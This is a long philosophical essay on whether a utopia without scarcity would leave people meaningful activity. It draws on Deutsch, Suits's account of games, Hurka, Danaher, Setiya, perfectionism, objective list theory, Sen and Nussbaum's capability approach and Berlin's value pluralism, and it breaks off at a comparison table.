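The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that inquiry never has to stop. By a problem he means a conflict between ideas, for example between a theory and an observation. People solve it by guessing at a better explanation and criticising the guess. But any explanation may contain mistakes, and a good one usually raises questions nobody could have asked before. Once biologists knew that DNA carries inherited traits, they could ask how cells use it. Deutsch concludes that problems are inevitable. He also thinks they are soluble, because people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they find out how. He would reject premise (1) as well, since he thinks people can always improve their society.

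The point about mistakes shows only that people can never be certain they have finished. They might still have finished, just as a physicist could hold the final, true theory and go on doubting it. The point about new questions is better, although it relies on how inquiry has gone so far.

Arithmetic provides a firmer case. Building on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, J. B. Rosser proved in 1936 that no consistent set of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers if the axioms are strong enough for basic arithmetic and a machine could list them. (Axioms are consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from them.) For any such set, A₀, there is a statement, G₀, that A₀ neither proves nor refutes. A mathematician can add G₀ as a new axiom, and the larger set, A₁, is still consistent. But the theorem applies to A₁ too, so there is another unsettled statement, G₁, and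 adding that one leads to G₂, and so on without end.

No single method can settle every question about whole numbers, so mathematicians will always have a use for new ideas. An infinite supply of questions wouldn't ensure this by itself, since one method solves all of the infinitely many multiplication problems. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the leftover questions will be interesting. Gödel's own example is, in effect, "This statement cannot be proved", and few people would want to spend a lifetime on statements like that. Kagan's complaint about the billionth painting could also apply to new axioms.

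So Suits cannot be right that his utopians know everything, at least if that includes every truth of arithmetic. They would still have some real inquiry left, unless their machines did it for them.

### An endless supply and a human share

In July 2025, experimental AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems have known answers, but AI systems can also search for proofs that nobody has found. If they eventually find most new proofs, people could discover less and less mathematics even if there is always more to discover.

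Deutsch thinks people can understand anything a machine can, given enough time and memory. Even if he is right, machines may understand it first. Whether this matters depends on what people want from inquiry. A girl who works out for herself why there are infinitely many prime numbers has solved a problem, although Euclid solved it more than two thousand years ago. Someone who wants to be the first to know something would lose more.

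The girl could also have looked up the answer. If every answer is available on request, people can keep working things out only by choosing not to ask. The problem is then partly one they set themselves, as when someone does a crossword without checking the solution. Suits drew the same conclusion about his utopia, where he counted scientific research as a game.

### What a game is

Suits defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, which Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers, illustrate with golf:

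- a *goal* that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in the ground;
- *permitted means*, such as hitting the ball with clubs;
- *rules that forbid more efficient means*, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in;
- *acceptance of the rules* because they make the activity possible. The golfer agrees not to carry the ball because she wants to play golf.

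Without the last part, the definition would cover people who only lack equipment. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

Yorke reports John Tasioulas's objection that Suits's definition of a game would include the lawful punishment of criminals, since courts could punish people faster without trials. But courts accept the rules of evidence to avoid punishing innocent people, not just so that they can enjoy a trial. The definition does count mountaineering as a game, because climbers refuse to take a helicopter. This result is unexpected, but Suits accepted it, and it does little to weaken the definition.

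### Games as the ideal of existence

In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper plays all summer while an ant stores food, and when winter comes the grasshopper has nothing to eat. Suits makes the Grasshopper his hero. The Grasshopper argues that people work so that one day they will not have to. If they succeed, they will do only what they value for its own sake, which Suits calls "the ideal of existence".

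But then most of their present activities disappear. Nobody can do a good deed because nobody needs one. Artists have no hopes, fears or tragedies to draw on, and love and friendship survive only in a very weak form. According to Yorke, Suits expects people in this condition to kill themselves or go mad unless they find something worth doing. Games can give them that because games supply their own obstacles. Someone who misses work can do it as a game. One character in the dialogue could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. The joy of winning and the bitterness of losing would bring back emotion, and with it art, friendship and perhaps a morality of good sportsmanship.

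Even if games were all that people had left, it would not follow that games were the best thing people could have. To show that they were, Suits must also claim that the lost activities were valuable only because the world lacked something. This may be true of nursing, but it is hard to believe about friendship. Two old friends who need nothing from each other can still enjoy a walk together without making it a game.

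Other critics dispute the claim that only games would be left. Archer and Wildman (2019), in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, point out that some games require players to engage with works of art, so people who played them would not have given up art. *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* (2019) calls it obviously false that people in Utopia would inevitably play games, but defends the view that they could. Yorke adds that boredom alone seldom drives anyone to suicide, and that people with nothing to do might try to master their own minds instead.

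Suits also changed his claim. In a later essay that Yorke quotes, he calls his Utopia "logically inevitable" but denies that it is "ideally desirable". A defender of utopia needs to show that such a life would be good, and its inevitability is no evidence of that. Thomas Hurka, in his half of *Games and the Good*, makes the safer claim that games are just one of the good things a utopia could offer. This is enough to answer (3), because people who play games still have problems to solve.

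### Are games possible without scarcity?

Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, argue that by Suits's own definitions nobody in his Utopia could play a game. Their argument starts with Smith, who takes the long way home because he wants a stroll, and so seems to follow a rule against the more efficient route. To keep this walk from counting as a game, Suits defined efficiency as using as little as possible of a *limited* resource. The long route is then less efficient only if Smith's time is limited. If he has to get home before dark, for example, he is racing the sun, which is a game.

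This leads to a contradiction:

1. A game needs a rule that makes people less efficient.
2. Nobody can be less efficient unless some resource is scarce.
3. In Utopia nothing is scarce.
4. So nobody in Utopia can play a game.

Suits replied in the posthumously published sequel to his book, where he called games "scarcity generators". The world has no shortage of playing cards, but a card game allows only fifty-two of them. The players invent this scarcity, so it doesn't reduce the plenty around them. Premise 3 would then mean only that nothing is scarce outside games.

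Erspamer and Ridge think this fails because inefficiency is always relative to a goal, and a game has two. One can be reached without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. In Utopia a golfer can get any number of balls into holes by telepathy, so no resource for reaching this goal is scarce. The other goal is to win, which she can do only by following the rules. For this goal, strokes are scarce, because she wants to use as few as she can. But the rules don't rule out a more efficient way of winning, because breaking them, for example by dropping the ball in by hand, is cheating and doesn't count as winning.

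This seems right as a criticism of Suits's definitions, but it does not show that golf would be impossible in a rich society. Even if her machines could move the ball for her, the golfer would find a long putt with a club as hard as anyone does today. Her strength and concentration would still be limited, and machines would improve them only if she asked.

Erspamer and Ridge suggest a repair, which they take from Hurka. On his revised definition, people accept the rules of a game because the rules make it difficult, and they value the challenge. Smith is then not playing a game if he takes the long way for the scenery. A professional who plays only for money still counts as playing a game, provided that enough other people follow the same rules for the challenge. Games of pure chance, such as roulette, are harder to fit because they take no skill. Hurka replies that winning at roulette is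 difficult in the sense of being unlikely. This seems a stretch, but a defender of utopia can accept it, because a good utopia doesn't require a definition of games that fits roulette perfectly.

### Games that nobody can describe yet

Yorke worries instead that Suits never described the games that would keep his utopians interested. Suits wrote only that the games would be wonderful, and that people should start inventing them now in case they solve their other problems too soon. In *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, Rust (2024) states the worry as a dilemma. If utopian games are much like ours, they cannot make an endless life tolerable. If they are very different, we cannot know what they are like, so we have no reason to aim at a society built around them.

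For the first half of the dilemma, Yorke considers familiar games and finds most of them unsuitable. Noughts and crosses is dull once a player knows the best moves. He thinks chess would become just as dull for people with unlimited time to study it and access to all knowledge. Snakes and ladders gives players nothing to decide. Boxing injures people, and some other games require lying.

He is too strict about chess. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and people still play because neither player knows the moves a computer would find. A game that a machine has solved can still be a problem for two friends. Games also do not all have to stay interesting forever. If each one lasts fifty years, people will need many of them, and anyone who enjoys inventing games can help supply them.

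Yorke compares a present-day designer of utopian games to a caveman trying to entertain us with a sport called Throw-a-Rock. People who had never known scarcity might find our love of competition crude, and we might find their games dull. But Yorke grants that something like Throw-a-Rock may be the ancestor of the shot put. If so, the caveman would recognise at least one Olympic event, despite the very wide gap between his culture and ours.

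Rust answers Yorke with what Suits called open games, which people already play. A closed game such as chess has a goal that ends it. In an open game, the players try to keep the game going, as children do in make-believe or two people do when they try to keep a table-tennis ball in play for as long as possible. Rust argues that open games could also hold the interest of people who never died. Steffen Borge, another critic of Suits, doubts that such games would capture anyone's imagination.

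Open games make the utopian life easier to understand, since we already know what it is like to play them. It is much less certain that they could fill a very long life. Children who love make-believe usually give it up, and we have no evidence about how adults would find it over ten thousand years. But this difficulty comes from immortality. People who live for eighty years only need games that can hold their interest for decades, as chess and football already do.

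### Why difficulty might be good

If games are only a way to pass the time, they will not satisfy a critic who thinks a good life needs problems. Hurka gives a reason to value them more highly, arguing that difficult activities are good in themselves because difficulty is most of what makes a success an achievement. Tying a shoelace is too easy to be an achievement for most people. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale, and the obvious explanation is that it is harder.

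He supports this with Nozick's experience machine, whose user may think she is climbing Everest. According to Hurka, she lacks a rational connection to reality. This connection consists of knowledge, in which her beliefs match the world, and achievement, in which she makes the world match her aims and does not succeed by luck.

Hurka gives a simple model of why complicated achievements are worth more. Suppose a chess player wins by reaching two intermediate goals, and reaches each of those through two smaller ones. She has achieved seven goals. Each is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal that she achieved as a means to it:

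- the four smallest goals: 4 × 1 = 4
- the two intermediate goals: 2 × (1 + 2) = 6
- the win: 1 + 6 = 7

Her total is 17, whereas seven unrelated goals would be worth 7. If she reached the six lesser goals but lost the game by bad luck, her total would be 10. Hurka does not take the numbers literally. But her total is the same whether or not anybody needed her to win, so by this measure a person in a utopia can achieve as much as anyone.

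The model works better for chess than for weightlifting, where much of the difficulty is brute strength. Hurka admits that he is unsure why people admire weightlifters more than winners of pie-eating contests. The philosopher Gwen Bradford answers the first part of this puzzle, why weightlifting is admirable at all. In *Achievement* (2015) she argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about a result, and that an activity is difficult for someone if it demands enough intense effort from her. Bradford is a perfectionist, meaning she thinks it is good to exercise the characteristic human capacities, and she counts the will, which effort exercises, among them. A weightlifter exercises her will to an extraordinary degree, even though her goal is simple.

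Bradford's account also explains why a better machine need not spoil an achievement. A forklift can easily raise the same weight, but lifting it is still hard for the woman. A treatment that made the lift easy for her would spoil the achievement. To still achieve things, people who can redesign their bodies would have to leave some things hard or find harder ones.

Effort alone is not a very plausible measure of value, however. A man who spends a year moving a gravel heap with tweezers makes a great effort, but we would be more likely to worry about him than to admire him. Hurka can explain this, since he suggests giving little value to achievements that only repeat one kind of task. He also considers the objection that difficulty does not make genocide better, and says that anyone moved by it can hold that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. Difficulty could still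 add value to games under this restriction, because an aim like getting a ball into a hole is at least neutral.

Hurka finds a second good in games that people play for love. If difficulty is good, then it is also good to love an activity because it is difficult, just as it is good to be pleased by another person's happiness. He cites the baseball player Pete Rose, who was notorious for his desire to win but told an opposing coach during a World Series game that, whoever won, they were in the greatest game ever played.

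*Games and the Good Life* attributes the reverse view to Tasioulas, that achievement in a game is valuable because play is good. The essay itself argues that which value explains the other varies from game to game, and that even poor players can achieve something of value. This matters for a whole society because most people are not very good at most games. A beginner who finally returns her sister's serve has achieved something, and an afternoon spent laughing at missed serves may be good for both sisters even if neither achieves anything.

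### Are artificial stakes enough?

Suits thought nobody in Utopia could play poker, because losing money wouldn't matter to players who can have anything they like. Bridge would survive, since people play it without betting. He may have been wrong about poker, because players could bet something that stays scarce, such as an hour of the loser's company. But most games don't need a bet. People care who wins a village cricket match simply because they have decided to try to win.

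Chosen obstacles will not be enough for some people, because they want the result to matter to somebody outside the game. Suits considered a society in which people play games that they believe are productive work. They would feel that their work mattered, but they would be wrong, like the farm workers whom Mond refuses to replace. Anyone who thinks contact with reality is part of a good life has to reject this solution.

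Hurka concedes part of the complaint, which is that lives in Suits's Utopia would lack one real good. He thinks an activity is itself better when it succeeds in producing something good, and that this is why Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Tiger Woods. People in Utopia could carry out every step of farming or medicine, but nobody would go hungry or stay sick without their work.

Utopia could lack a good that the present world has and still be better overall. Hurka recalls G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, because it would contain no real pain. Few people would add pain to a world so that others could feel compassion. Hurka thinks that the value of achieving difficult things for their own sake could help make Utopia better overall, despite the goods it lacks. Premise (4) is therefore too strong if it means that a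 good life needs problems of need. It may well be true if it means only that a good life needs something difficult to do, but a utopia can provide that.

### Danaher's virtual utopia

Danaher makes the fullest case for such a life in *Automation and Utopia*. He compares two responses to machines that outperform people. In a *cyborg utopia*, people merge with technology to keep up. In a *virtual utopia*, they leave the important work to machines and spend their time on games and other activities whose results matter little outside the activity. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, partly because he worries that cyborgs would still have to compete for work, when automation could have ended that competition.

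Danaher's virtual utopia could include a chess club, which counts as virtual because its stakes are low and the players have made them up. Not everything in the utopia would have to happen inside a computer. Much else about the club is real, including the skill, the effort, the friendships and the disappointment of losing. Most of Nozick's objection to the experience machine therefore does not apply to it, because the players correctly believe that they are playing chess.

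Danaher's utopia gives people achievement and a wide choice of ends, and it can include other players who need them. But it cannot supply the good that Hurka says is missing, and someone who has devoted her life to curing disease may find even an excellent chess club a poor substitute for her work. She may be right about her own life, but her grandchildren, who have never known disease, might not feel the same.

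A more practical danger is that people who spend all their time on games may stop paying attention to the machines that feed them. Decisions about those machines have high stakes, so they cannot be part of a virtual utopia in Danaher's sense. If people hand over these decisions too, they will depend on whoever or whatever makes them, and may be unable to take the decisions back. They could avoid this by continuing, alongside their games, to solve some problems of living together themselves, for example by voting, even if a machine would be faster.

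## Flourishing as activity, excellence and capability

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes *movements*, such as building a house or losing weight, which stop when they reach their goal, from *actualities*, such as seeing, thinking and living well, which have no such stopping point. His test is whether someone can be doing a thing and already have done it. A man who is building a house has not yet built it, whereas a man who is looking at the sea has already seen it and can go on looking. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle adds that seeing is complete at any moment because it needs nothing later to complete it.

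Scholars disagree about how far to rely on the passage in the *Metaphysics*. Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, accepts that Aristotle wrote it but considers it an isolated fragment, and he warns against reading its distinction into the *Ethics*. He may be right about Aristotle, but a defender of utopia needs only the distinction, whether or not Aristotle used it elsewhere.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), gives a modern version. An activity is *telic*, from the Greek word for a goal, if it aims at an end point, and *atelic* if it does not. Walking home is telic because it is over when you get home. Going for a walk is atelic, since you can stop but there is nothing to complete. (Aristotle lists walking as a movement, but Setiya follows a reading on which he meant walking from one place to another.)

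Setiya thinks something is wrong with a life whose most important activities are all telic, meaning that they aim at completion. A person who cares most about her projects spends her days trying to finish them, and a finished project can no longer give her life a purpose. He compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". His example is a scientist who solves one problem after another and wonders what her work amounts to. More problems or a longer life would not help her, because she would treat each new problem the same way. Setiya thinks Mill had the same difficulty, since he had devoted himself to reforming the world and success would have ended the task.

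### Building a house and living with a friend

Step (3) of the argument against utopia is that people whose every desire is fulfilled have no reason to act. Suppose Tom wants to build a house and to live in it with his friend Sam. When the house is finished, his first desire is fulfilled and he has no more building to do. His second desire is fulfilled when Sam moves in, but it stays fulfilled only while Tom keeps acting on it, by cooking, talking and settling disagreements with Sam. The same is true of a father's desire to go on bringing up his daughter. Step (3) is therefore false of any society whose people want to live with friends, bring up children or govern themselves.

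The critic can reply that living with a friend consists of small telic tasks, such as cooking a meal or watching a film to the end. Setiya told MIT News, in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, that nobody could "complete the project of hanging out with your friends", but he concedes in his paper that friends have to spend their time on some endeavour. Friendship would be at risk if a utopia ran out of endeavours, but these don't have to be useful. Setiya imagines friends who build a matchstick model of a baseball stadium to spend time together, and when they finish it they can build another.

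### Is that enough for a meaningful life?

In *Against Seizing the Day*, Kauppinen accepts that atelic activities do not aim at a final state, but points out that they are still over when they end. He doubts that walks and evenings with friends can make a life meaningful, and imagines a slacker who gives up all his projects for them. Even though the slacker was not trying to achieve anything, he has still achieved nothing and has little to be proud of.

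Kauppinen has more faith in activities that he calls *weakly atelic*. They have no end point, but they serve a value distinct from the activity, so people can do them well or badly, and the value lasts only as long as somebody keeps it going. A country needs governing every day, unlike a canal, which people only have to dig once. His main example is Lisa, a volunteer who runs a dog shelter. She would have to close it in a utopia where nobody abandoned dogs, but being a good friend or parent is also weakly atelic and doesn't depend on such a misfortune.

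He also defends ordinary projects. A woman who finishes a philosophy degree still benefits from it, because it helps her choose better goals and pursue them more skilfully. A musician can keep improving without ever reaching a final standard. This seems right, and it makes Setiya's scientist less pitiable, since each discovery may enable her to make the next.

Kauppinen is less convincing when he argues that an atelic activity is worth doing only if the goal it serves is worth pursuing. His example is an accountant who does complex mathematics to swindle pensioners, and it would be odd to praise her for enjoying the process. But the friends with the matchsticks have little reason to want a model stadium. They build it because they want to spend the evening together, so the activity gives them a reason to pursue the goal.

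Setiya also asks what would be worth doing in a world without serious troubles. Aristotle remarks that only a murderous person would make enemies of his friends in order to have a battle to fight. Like fighting a battle, Mill's campaigns for reform were valuable because something was wrong. If everything worth doing were like this, the best we could hope for would be a life that was not bad, and we would have no reason to be glad we were born. Aristotle's alternative was contemplation, and Mill's was poetry. Setiya adds composing music, which would be valuable even if nothing were wrong with the world, because people have reason to listen to music.

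### Which capacities count

Perfectionists offer a more general account of the activities worth going on with, which is that they develop and exercise human capacities. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes a broad perfectionism, which simply lists goods such as knowledge and difficult achievement, from a narrow one, which bases those goods on human nature. The broad version is hard to tell apart from an objective list theory. The narrow version has to say which capacities belong to human nature, and Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, reviews three ways of choosing them:

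- *Capacities that only humans have.* This leaves out pleasure, which other animals feel. It may also let in deliberate psychological cruelty, which perhaps only humans are capable of.
- *Capacities that no human can lack.* This lets in trivial ones, such as the capacity to block someone's view of the sun. It leaves out practical reasoning, because some human beings cannot reason about what to do.
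- *Capacities that our judgments about well-being pick out.* This gives more sensible results but looks circular, because human nature was supposed to explain those judgments.

Gilabert answers by dropping the appeal to human nature. On his view, a person's life goes well when she develops and exercises her *valuable* capacities, whether or not other people or animals share them. He denies that this is circular, because our judgments about well-being are evidence of which capacities are valuable, while the value of the capacities explains why exercising them is good for her. In the same way, a doctor can infer an infection from a fever even though the infection causes the fever.

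This removes the circularity, but it makes perfectionism less ambitious. Narrow perfectionists hoped to derive the good from facts about what human beings are. Gilabert instead starts with capacities he already considers valuable and connects them with human dignity. Anyone who disagrees about which capacities give people dignity will also disagree about what is good for them.

Whichever capacities count, people usually have to exercise them for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that we cannot compel someone to develop all her capacities or to take part in valuable relationships. Parents can pay for a child's piano lessons, but they can't do the practising. Similarly, if a machine proves a theorem for a woman, it has not exercised her reasoning, even if she wanted the theorem proved. Choosing ends and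 working towards them are among the main capacities that people exercise in a good life, so perfectionists have a reason to value agency even where nobody needs its results.

### Can people reach perfection?

On this theory, a capacity is good for someone when she uses it, so a perfect life would still give her things to do. A violinist who has become as good as she can be has no reason to stop playing. Playing at her best is the good she was working towards, and she would lose it if she retired at her peak. A perfectionist can therefore believe in a maximum without accepting (3).

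Whether there is a maximum depends on the version of the theory. If the best life develops a person's nature as far as possible, a brilliant woman who settles for modest accomplishments falls short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that perfectionists who care more about a successful life than about human nature can set a threshold, which she would meet with enough friendship, knowledge and beauty. Time also limits everyone, however gifted. Someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day and plays the violin for eight has eight left for everything else.

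There may not be a single best way to divide her day, either. If nobody can rank friendship against understanding, a life rich in one may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a life rich in the other. Then perhaps no life is strictly perfect, but many are very good. The same could be true of societies, so a utopia might be impossible to improve and still not be better than every alternative.

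Some perfectionists also give extra weight to the greatest accomplishments. Suppose the value of a person's development equals the square of her skill. Raising an expert from 9 to 10 then adds 100 − 81 = 19, whereas raising a beginner from 1 to 2 adds 4 − 1 = 3. A society that followed this view and had one spare teacher would send her to the expert. A utopia with enough teachers for both would make this less harsh, but the view would still imply that the expert's progress matters more.

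### People who redesign their own nature

Narrow perfectionists usually take human nature as given. In Bostrom's solved world people could change it, which is a problem for anyone who measures a life by how fully a person has developed her nature. Suppose a woman has ten capacities and has fully developed six, so she scores 60 per cent. She could practise for years to develop the other four, or have a technician delete them and score 100 per cent the same day. On this measure, Egan's Peer could become perfect by reducing himself to a mind that can only carve table legs.

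A perfectionist might answer that her good depends on the nature she was born with. That would make deleting capacities bad for her, but it would also mean that gaining new ones could not be good for her, which is hard to believe. Gilabert mentions cats' night vision and dolphins' sonar as capacities people might have reason to give themselves. It would be strange to tell a blind woman who could find her way by sonar that it did her no good because sonar is not part of human nature.

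Gilabert's version handles both cases. The woman who deletes four valuable capacities is worse off because she has lost them, and the one who gains sonar can be better off because she has something valuable to use. But his version makes it much less certain that flourishing has a maximum, since a better life may always be possible if people can keep adding worthwhile capacities. Perfectionists would also need to decide which additions are worthwhile. Facts about existing human beings would be little help in deciding whether someone should give herself the ability to taste magnetic fields, for example.

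### Are lists of goods arbitrary?

Objective list theorists, who count several things as good for people whether or not they want them, do not have to settle what human nature is. *The Desirability of the Good*, a defence of the theory, proposes six goods: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health. It allows that the list may grow and that nobody needs all six to a high degree.

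Critics ask why these things are on the list and others are not. Philosophers disagree about whether to include religion, play and virtue, and a list that anyone can lengthen or shorten at will explains nothing. One reply is that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and a hedonist may have little to say about why pleasure is good. This is fair, but it still leaves the list theorist with six unexplained goods instead of the hedonist's one.

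*The Desirability of the Good* offers a better reply, a test with five conditions. A thing belongs on the list if and only if:

1. most people want it most of the time;
2. most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it beforehand;
3. the satisfaction lasts;
4. people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it;
5. people miss it badly when they lose it.

Many people want revenge and get some satisfaction from it, but it fails the third condition because the satisfaction soon fades. Health meets that condition because anyone who falls ill discovers how much it was worth, even though healthy people seldom think about it. The first condition treats widespread desire only as evidence that a thing is good, so it does not make this a desire theory.

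The test is useful, but it relies on how most people react, which a society can influence. The citizens of the World State want soma, enjoy it, would miss it terribly and take it all their lives. Lasting love would be much less likely to pass the test among them, because Mond's government has trained them to avoid it. The theorist can reply that only people who have experienced both should be asked, but conditioned people may be unable to appreciate love when they try it. To discount their answers, the theorist needs an independent reason to think the conditioning has distorted their judgment.

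Achievement is the good that matters most to a utopia without useful work. *The Desirability of the Good* accepts stamp collecting as an achievement but rejects counting blades of grass, because it holds that a goal must have a recognisable place in human life. Which goals have such a place can change. Climbing mountains for pleasure would have puzzled most people a thousand years ago, and people in a utopia may come to recognise projects that now look pointless. The rule excludes eccentric hobbies merely because they are rare.

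### Goods that leave people cold

The other common objection is that objective lists can separate what is good for people from what they want. If a man does not want friends and takes no pleasure in company, it seems odd to insist that friendship is good for him.

*The Desirability of the Good* replies that most reasonable people come to value the listed goods once they have had them. This reply works well for a shy man who doesn't want friends, makes some after much persuasion, and finds his life much better. It is weaker for a hermit who has had good friends, remembers them kindly and still prefers to live alone. The essay accepts that some people will go on feeling alienated, and says that no life has to include every good. But its view still implies that the hermit's life would be better with friendship in it, unless he had to give up something else to have it.

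Coming to like a thing also isn't proof that it was good before. Parfit's addict wants his injections only after somebody has addicted him. The theorist can reply that the injections give no pleasure, while friendship supports many other parts of life, but then the later desire explains little of why friendship is good. If a society plans to offer people goods they don't yet want, it matters how they come to want them, because the shy man can still say no after an introduction and a few free evenings, but not after his brain has been rewritten.

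### Having an opportunity and using it

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a way to judge societies without deciding which opportunities each person should take. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, he argued that equality should concern what people are able to do and be, rather than the goods they own or the satisfaction they feel. He later used the term *functionings* for the things a person actually does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well fed, and *capability* for the combinations of functionings open to her.

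Sen's best-known example compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both are hungry, but the one who fasts could eat. The same difference appears among people who are doing well. If Anna can teach, farm or paint and Ben can only paint, Anna has more capability, even if both paint and so have the same functioning. Sen thinks choosing to paint when you could have farmed may itself be a valuable functioning, so Anna's extra options can matter even if she never uses them.

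Sen's approach focuses on what people can do with the things a rich society supplies, so abundance is an incomplete test of a utopia. A machine that delivers any book on request is of little use to a man who cannot read. A woman in a wheelchair may need a ramp before she can use a free theatre ticket.

The capability approach focuses on what people are able to do, and much less on whether they do it. On Sand's reading, the passengers in *WALL-E* could withdraw from their comforts. If so, an approach that considers only opportunities gives little reason to object to their situation. But some opportunities disappear when people do not use them. A person who has not walked for thirty years may be unable to get up, and citizens who have left every decision to machines may no longer know how to make one together. A society that wants people to keep these capabilities therefore has a reason to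 care whether at least some people exercise them.

### A fixed list, and who decides

Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, thinks it needs a list of the capabilities that matter. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she names ten that every society should secure for each citizen up to a threshold: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

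Sen uses lists of capabilities for particular purposes but refuses to endorse one list for all societies and all times. He thinks people should choose and weigh capabilities through public discussion, and that a theorist who fixes the list in advance leaves them little to discuss. Nussbaum replies that without a list we cannot say why freedom of worship matters more than a wider choice of washing powder. She treats her list as open to revision and lets each country specify the details.

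Each has a good point. In a public discussion, a majority might leave out the capabilities of people it despises. But a list written in 1900 would not have included internet access, and one written today will presumably miss something that people in a utopia consider essential. It seems sensible to protect a short list now, including the freedom to revise it.

Critics also call Nussbaum's list paternalistic, since it sets out what people ought to value. Her main defence is that a government should secure opportunities and let adults decide whether to use them. Giving people plenty of chances to play, while leaving them free to work all the time, is much less paternalistic than requiring them to play. But she allows governments to require functioning from children, for example by making them go to school, because they will otherwise lack the capability as adults. Offering an opportunity can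 also change the lives of people who refuse it. If a village has lived without telephones for religious reasons, its way of life may be harder to keep up once every teenager can have one.

### The five theories compared

| Theory | Does it imply a maximum? | Does agency count in itself? | Are problems needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, unless pleasure has a ceiling | No | Only if pleasure depends on them |
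| Desire theory | Depends on how it counts desires | Only for people who want it for its own sake | Only if people want them |
| Perfectionism | Perhaps, while people's capacities stay fixed | Yes | Difficult ones, but not problems of need |
| Objective list theory | Not by itself | Yes, if autonomy is on the list | Some difficulty, if achievement is on the list |
| Capability approach | No, though Nussbaum sets a minimum | Yes | No, but people need the chance to take them on |

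For a hedonist who adds up pleasure, another pleasant hour always makes a life better, so only the limits of brains and lifespans set a maximum. Epicurus disagreed because he thought pleasure cannot increase once pain has gone. Desire theorists who add up satisfactions also have no maximum in their theory, since each new satisfied desire raises the total, but for those who count only frustrations, a life with no frustrated desires cannot be improved. An objective list specifies which things are good but not how much of each is enough. Nussbaum's threshold is the minimum everyone must have, and people can have more.

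Hedonists value agency only for the pleasure it brings. Desire theorists would say that making her own decisions benefits a woman if she wants to make them, but not if she would rather take advice. Perfectionists value agency whether or not she wants it. Objective list theorists can agree, but a list containing only pleasure and knowledge would give them no reason to. Proponents of the capability approach value agency because a capability is a choice between real alternatives.

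None of the five theories says that a good life needs hunger or disease. Perfectionists come closest to the critic's premise (4), since people can hardly exercise their reasoning or will fully on easy tasks, but Setiya's composer can find enough difficulty in writing a string quartet. List theorists who include achievement think it requires some difficulty for the same reason, although a person who achieves little may still have a good life through friendship and art. The capability approach requires even less, since a society could meet its standard if everyone could take on hard problems and nobody did. A perfectionist would think those people were wasting their lives, while a proponent of the capability approach would object only if they could no longer choose to live differently.

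## Goods that conflict, and societies that allow many ways of life

A society that makes people practise their talents will probably achieve more than one that lets them neglect those talents, but its people will have less freedom. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that no society could escape such conflicts. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, he describes the opposite belief, which he found in nearly every great philosopher he read as a student. They assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together like a jigsaw puzzle. Anyone who knew all these answers would know what a perfect life was.

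Machiavelli changed Berlin's mind. Machiavelli wanted to restore something like the Roman republic, which needed brave, proud citizens who knew how to seize an opportunity. Christian humility would not produce such a state. He thought people had to choose between the two, though he did not call humility a false virtue. Berlin drew the more general conclusion, now known as value pluralism, that there are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot be reduced to one.

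Berlin denies that this is relativism. For a relativist, differences in values are like differences in taste: if I like coffee and you like champagne, there is nothing more to say. But a modern reader can understand what the ancient Greeks lived for, and even admire it, without wanting to live that way. Berlin could not, however, understand people who worshipped wood only because it was wood, so he concludes that there are many human values, but not infinitely many.

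### What the argument rules out

Berlin's pluralism combines two claims about values. They can be *incompatible*, meaning that a society cannot fully realise both, and *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure ranks them. A concert and a dinner at the same hour are incompatible, but a woman who would much rather hear the concert can easily rank them. In the address, Berlin applies the word "incommensurable" to whole cultures. The Homeric Greeks, for example, were cruel, but they created the *Iliad*, which no gentler age could have written. Berlin says only that there is "no clear reply" to the question of how much of one value to give up for another.

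A perfect society is impossible if ultimate values are incompatible. Berlin (1996), in *A Philosophical Self-Portrait*, writes that a world combining all such values "cannot be conceived, let alone exist". The inference is sound, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt that the values are incompatible. MacCallum (1967), in *Berlin on the Compatibility of Values, Ideals, and "Ends"*, calls the belief that they are compatible the "compatibility conviction", and notes that Berlin considered it harmful as well as false.

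Some of Berlin's examples depend on scarcity. He imagines an artist whose devotion to a masterpiece leaves his family in squalor. A rich society could feed and house them, but they would still want his evenings, and he cannot spend the same evening with them and in the studio. Justice and mercy conflict in a different way, because a judge cannot both give a thief the full sentence he deserves and let him off. Berlin replies that anyone who claims the two would harmonise in a perfect world must mean something else by the words. This reply is convincing for justice and mercy but less so for liberty and equality, since people could have equal liberty without contradiction.

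Suppose that liberty and equality do conflict, that we can score each from 0 to 10, and that only four societies are possible:

| Society | Liberty | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Northland | 8 | 4 |
| Midland | 6 | 6 |
| Southland | 4 | 8 |
| Outland | 5 | 5 |

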